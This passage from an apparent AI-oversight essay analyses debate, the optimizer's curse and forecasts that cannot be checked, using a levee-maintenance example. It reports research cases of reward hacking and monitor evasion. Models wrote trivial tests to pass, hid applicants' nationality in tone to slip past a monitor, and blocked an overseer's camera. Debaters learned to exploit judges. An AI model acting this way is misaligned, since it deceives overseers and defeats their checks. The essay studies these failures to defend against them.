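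In all three experiments, the models that discussed a question also made the final forecasts. None of the experiments had two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, so they don't show whether debate would make the authority's own forecast more accurate. Debates about known facts give little reason to expect this. When Carro and colleagues tested four more proprietary models as judges, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one, GPT-5.2, from 84.85% to 90.4%. It did not significantly help any of the open-source models they tested.

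A designer could run the missing experiment on questions that resolve within months. The judge would give a forecast before and after each debate, and the designer would compare both forecasts with the average of the debaters' probabilities, because a judge who hears 5% and 20% can answer 12.5% without understanding either argument. The designer would need about 460 questions for the improvement to equal two standard errors, if debate helped as much as discussion between models with different information seemed to and the results varied as much.

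## Acting on forecasts that nothing can check

Even after trying all these methods, the authority may be unable to tell whether the old clay will hold until 2046. It still has to rule, and the easiest way is to accept whichever number sounded more convincing in the debate.

### Why the chosen plan looks too safe

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 maintenance plans, each with a true flood risk of 10%. The forecasts are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The authority adopts the plan with the lowest forecast. On average, the lowest of 100 such forecasts is about 2.5 standard deviations too low, so the winner's risk looks like

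10% − 2.5 × 3 points = 2.5%

The chosen option's real risk is still 10%. By picking the lowest forecast, the authority also picked the one that most understated the risk, even though nobody lied and the forecasting method wasn't biased.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if you always pick the option with the best estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. The effect grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options, where the average error is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The winning plan would then look like 7.5% with three options and 5.4% with ten.

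The plans don't have to be equally risky. Let the chosen plan have forecast f and true risk r, and let the safest plan have forecast f′ and true risk r′. The chosen plan has the lowest forecast, so f ≤ f′, and it can't be safer than the safest plan, so r ≥ r′. It follows that

r − f ≥ r′ − f′

If the forecasts are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the chosen plan's true risk is, on average, at least as high as its forecast.

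Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the authority would have expected before seeing it. Suppose the plans' true risks average 10% with a standard deviation of τ, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a bell curve. The corrected forecast is

10% + (forecast − 10%) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If σ is 3 points and τ is 1 point, a forecast of 2.5% becomes 9.25%. If τ is also 3 points, it becomes 6.25%. The authority therefore needs to know how large the forecast errors are, and it can't measure them without outcomes. The variance of the 100 forecasts gives only the sum τ² + σ². Comparing several forecasters would help, but it wouldn't detect any error they share.

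The correction can also change which option ranks first. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. An old plan with a long record is like the reliably labeled box, and an AI's newest ideas are like the other nine.

### How training makes the problem worse

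In the example of the 100 plans, the errors are due to luck. Training can add a worse kind of error, because debaters learn which false claims the judge tends to believe.

In early runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of the critic's replies. The replies got much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. A 150-word limit on replies prevented this exploitation in their experiment, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtler points. With the limit, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising.

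They could see the fall in accuracy because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems. If A wins more and more debates about twenty-year forecasts, A may be learning about rivers or about what the authority likes to hear. The designer has no accuracy figures, so cannot tell which.

Longer debates may help in some cases. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that using a judge's verdicts to pick the best of many answers can favor answers that fool the judge, and that extra rounds of debate reduced this effect. But the tasks were programming, puzzles and formal proofs, where a critic can point to a mistake that the judge can confirm.

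*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives evidence that training on an imperfect reward teaches models to persuade human evaluators even when the models are wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Nobody can reward forecasts about 2046 this way now, because nobody can yet check whether they are correct.

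Paul Christiano described the general pattern in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because the answer takes too long to arrive. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects goals that people can measure quickly to displace the ones they care about. For example, reducing reported crime could displace preventing crime. People can fix each bad measure when they notice it, but he expects this to become too hard eventually.

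*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't call its objections decisive. That dispute is about society as a whole. The authority's problem is narrower and harder to doubt, because a designer who rewards A for persuading the judge about 2046 is measuring persuasion directly.

### Ruling the claim out

The authority could refuse to hear such forecasts. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* turns this into a rule. Before the debate, debater B chooses which kinds of questions to block, up to a small share of all questions, such as 5%. If the debate reaches a blocked question, B can replace the judge's answer with any other. With ideal debaters, debater A can win only with an argument that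 holds even if any 5% of the judge's answers are wrong.

B's list of blocked questions could be too long to write down, so the designer can instead freeze a copy of B at the start and ask the copy whether it blocks each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it blocks more than its allowed share.

How much B can block depends heavily on which questions the designer counts. Forecasts about old clay might make up 1% of the questions the authority normally answers, but most of the questions at the end of levee debates. B could then block all the clay forecasts under a 5% limit on normal questions, but only a few under a 5% limit on the final questions.

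A commenter asks how anyone could set the limit without knowing how often the judge is wrong. One reply is that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Another is to raise the limit until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but a limit set this way might not be safe. The commenter also worries that B could block the answers A needs to prove a true claim.

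With blocking, the authority in the levee case could still find that the plan halves inspections on the oldest stretch and that A's figure for river flow was wrong, but it couldn't use either 5% or 20%. The outcome might then depend on who has the burden of proof. The plan would fail if A had to show that it is safe, and pass if B had to show that it is dangerous.

This rule removes the reward for inventing persuasive forecasts, and a designer can apply it automatically to many debates. But debaters can still hint at a forecast. Debater A could keep repeating, truthfully, that the stretch has passed every inspection for fifteen years, and leave the authority to infer the forecast itself.

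### Keeping to cheap mistakes

Another possibility is to use debate only where a wrong ruling does little harm. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to within a constant multiple of

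ρ × k × √T

Suppose the AI decides how soon to inspect individual levee sections. A mistake costs at most $10,000, and results come back after ten decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the formula gives a total of $10 million, or an average of $1,000 per decision. The average keeps falling as the AI learns.

Suppose authorities use the system for 50 twenty-year plans a year. They will make 1,000 decisions before the first result arrives, so k is 1,000. The total loss can't exceed ρ × T anyway, so, ignoring the constant, the formula is useful only when T is greater than k². That is a million decisions, or 20,000 years at this rate.

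Buhl and colleagues rely on low stakes in their safety case for an AI system doing AI research in a sealed data centre. The system might work for twelve hours and send out a paper, after which its developers reset the data centre. Debates cover every action, and the developers keep retraining the system on the results while it is in use (online training). They use a paper only if it passes several further debates. The safety case assumes that serious harm would take many bad actions, and that online training keeps bad actions rare.

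An irreversible levee plan violates both assumptions. One wrong ruling can flood the valley, and retraining after the flood would come too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails when stakes are high. They suggest generating many possible actions and training on debates about them before taking any, but consider this only a partial solution. If the authority then chose the action with the lowest forecast risk, that forecast would also tend to be too low because of the optimizer's curse.

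So the authority would use debates to choose which sections to inspect first, but would not let a single debate settle the whole plan. This policy is easy to defend, but small decisions can add up. If each postponed inspection adds 0.01 percentage points to the flood risk, a thousand of them add ten points. Christiano makes the same point about AI in general, warning that things could go wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. He also said on AXRP that once people have handed most work to AI systems, they may be unable to take it back. Similarly, an authority that has let its inspectors go may be unable to return to its old plan.

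### Trying the plan for a season

The authority could also adopt the plan in stages and stop if early results are bad. Suppose A and B both put the old plan's flood risk at 13%, and the authority tries the new plan for one season while it measures seepage. After high seepage, A would put the new plan's risk at 13% too, so returning to the old plan wouldn't change A's overall forecast of 5%. B gives high seepage a 50% chance, and a flood a 10% chance if seepage is normal. If the authority returns to the old plan after high seepage, B's forecast for the trial is

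50% × 13% + 50% × 10% = 11.5%

| | New plan for twenty years | Trial, stopping if seepage is high | Old plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's flood forecast | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| B's flood forecast | 20% | 11.5% | 13% |

Both debaters should now prefer the trial to the old plan, although they still disagree about the flood. The authority can approve the trial without deciding which of them is right.

This works only if the old plan would still carry a 13% risk after a season of high seepage. But high seepage might reveal weak clay, which is dangerous under either plan. Suppose B thinks the old plan's risk is 20% if seepage is high and 6% if it is normal. These still average 13%, but the old plan is now safer than the new one whatever the trial finds, so by B's numbers the authority shouldn't start the trial. Measuring seepage on a similar stretch under the old plan would help show whether the new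 plan caused the high seepage.

The authority should also set the stopping point before the trial begins. Otherwise A can later blame a bad reading on a wet spring. If B's whole case depends on how the clay behaves after 2040, good early readings could make the authority overconfident.

### Rewarding only the next step

Stages create a new risk if the AI also manages the levee and gets its reward from the test results. It could learn to pump water away from the gauges a month before each reading. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method meant to remove the reason for such schemes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

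Ordinary training = reward for this step + later rewards

MONA = reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

The AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer in advance. The overseer must not base approval on a step's results.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its poor programs could pass. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it got lower rewards but wrote better programs.

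In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

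The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent pushed in only one. The researchers could still get good behaviour after adding random errors to the overseer's estimates, but with larger errors the agent had to plan several steps ahead.

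The cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of a model finish each case and based approval on the result. The trained model learned to pass nationality to the copy in ways the monitor did not detect. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight to simulated hindsight because feedback based on simulated outcomes can reward the same kind of scheme.

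For the levee, the AI would propose a month's work at a time. An engineer would approve or reject each job according to its expected effect, and the AI would get its reward immediately. Seepage readings could still stop the plan, but they wouldn't affect the reward. The authority would no longer rule on a twenty-year plan, only on whether each month's work seems sensible.

The engineer's approval is also a forecast that nobody has checked. The errors added in the grid experiment were random, but an engineer who always underestimates how fast clay ages will make the same mistake every month. The AI would learn to propose the savings that this engineer wrongly considers safe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. They add that the AI may be more likely to mislead the overseer if it can explain its proposal first,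 which is a reason to have B criticise the explanation.

A better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, could give the approval instead. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and push up the price. The overseer would then approve the cheating without knowing it.

### Passing on the range

The authority's staff could also give its elected board both forecasts, with the reasons for each, instead of naming a winner. Sometimes the board won't need to choose between them. Suppose a serious flood would cost $200 million and the new plan saves $16 million over twenty years. The saving is worth eight percentage points of flood risk, so the plan is worthwhile if its risk is below 13% + 8% = 21%. Both forecasts, 5% and 20%, are below that limit. If the plan saves only $10 million, the limit is 18%, and the board has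 to decide how seriously to take B.

Ben-Haim describes a method for choosing without knowing how likely different errors are. The board sets the highest risk it will accept and asks how wrong each forecast could be before the plan exceeds it:

robustness = (highest acceptable risk − forecast) / typical size of error

The midpoint of the debaters' forecasts for the new plan is 12.5%, with a typical error of 7.5 points. The old plan's forecast is 13%, with a typical error of only one point because it has a long record. If the board will accept up to 15%, the new plan scores 0.33 (its 2.5-point margin divided by its typical error) and the old plan scores 2, so the old plan is the more robust choice despite its slightly higher forecast. If the board will accept only up to 13%, the old plan scores zero and the new plan 0.07. But somebody still has to estimate the typical errors, and the more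 robust plan isn't always the one more likely to stay within the limit.

A range from 5% to 20% can also look more reliable than it is. It shows only what two debaters said, and the true risk could be 30%. The board may be no better at judging clay than the staff were, but it has the authority to decide how much risk residents should bear.

Declining to rule can also distort training. If declining counts as a draw, a losing debater can avoid a loss by moving the argument to something nobody can check. The designer could avoid this by still rewarding the debaters on the claims the judge did check.

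### What it costs to refuse

A supporter of the plan can fairly object that refusing to use forecasts is also a decision with long-run consequences. The old plan's 13% is a forecast too. Suppose 100 authorities face the same choice. If the new plan's real risk is 5% and they all reject it, about eight more valleys will have a serious flood within twenty years than if they had all adopted it. If the real risk is 20%, about seven fewer will.

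Refusing can also rule out very good ideas. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues said that a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought people could still catch and fix most cheating. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people might not notice.

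The objection is strongest against ruling forecasts out altogether. The authority can count this year's savings from fewer inspections, but a flood in year eighteen is only a forecast. If the authority considers only claims it can check, it will count the savings and ignore the flood. A rule meant to stop debaters from exploiting uncheckable claims would then favour whatever is easiest to measure, which is the problem Christiano described.

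The objection has less force against a trial, because the authority still uses both debaters' forecasts and can change its mind. Unless B can show that one season would do lasting damage, or that the old plan is safer whatever the readings are, a trial is easier to defend than approving or rejecting the whole plan. For choices that can't be tried for a season, such as removing the levee, the authority could require the plan to look better even on the opponent's forecast. This test would reject the new maintenance plan, because B forecasts a 20% flood risk under it and 13% under the old plan. If A is right, rejecting it would leave the valley's flood risk eight percentage points higher than necessary.
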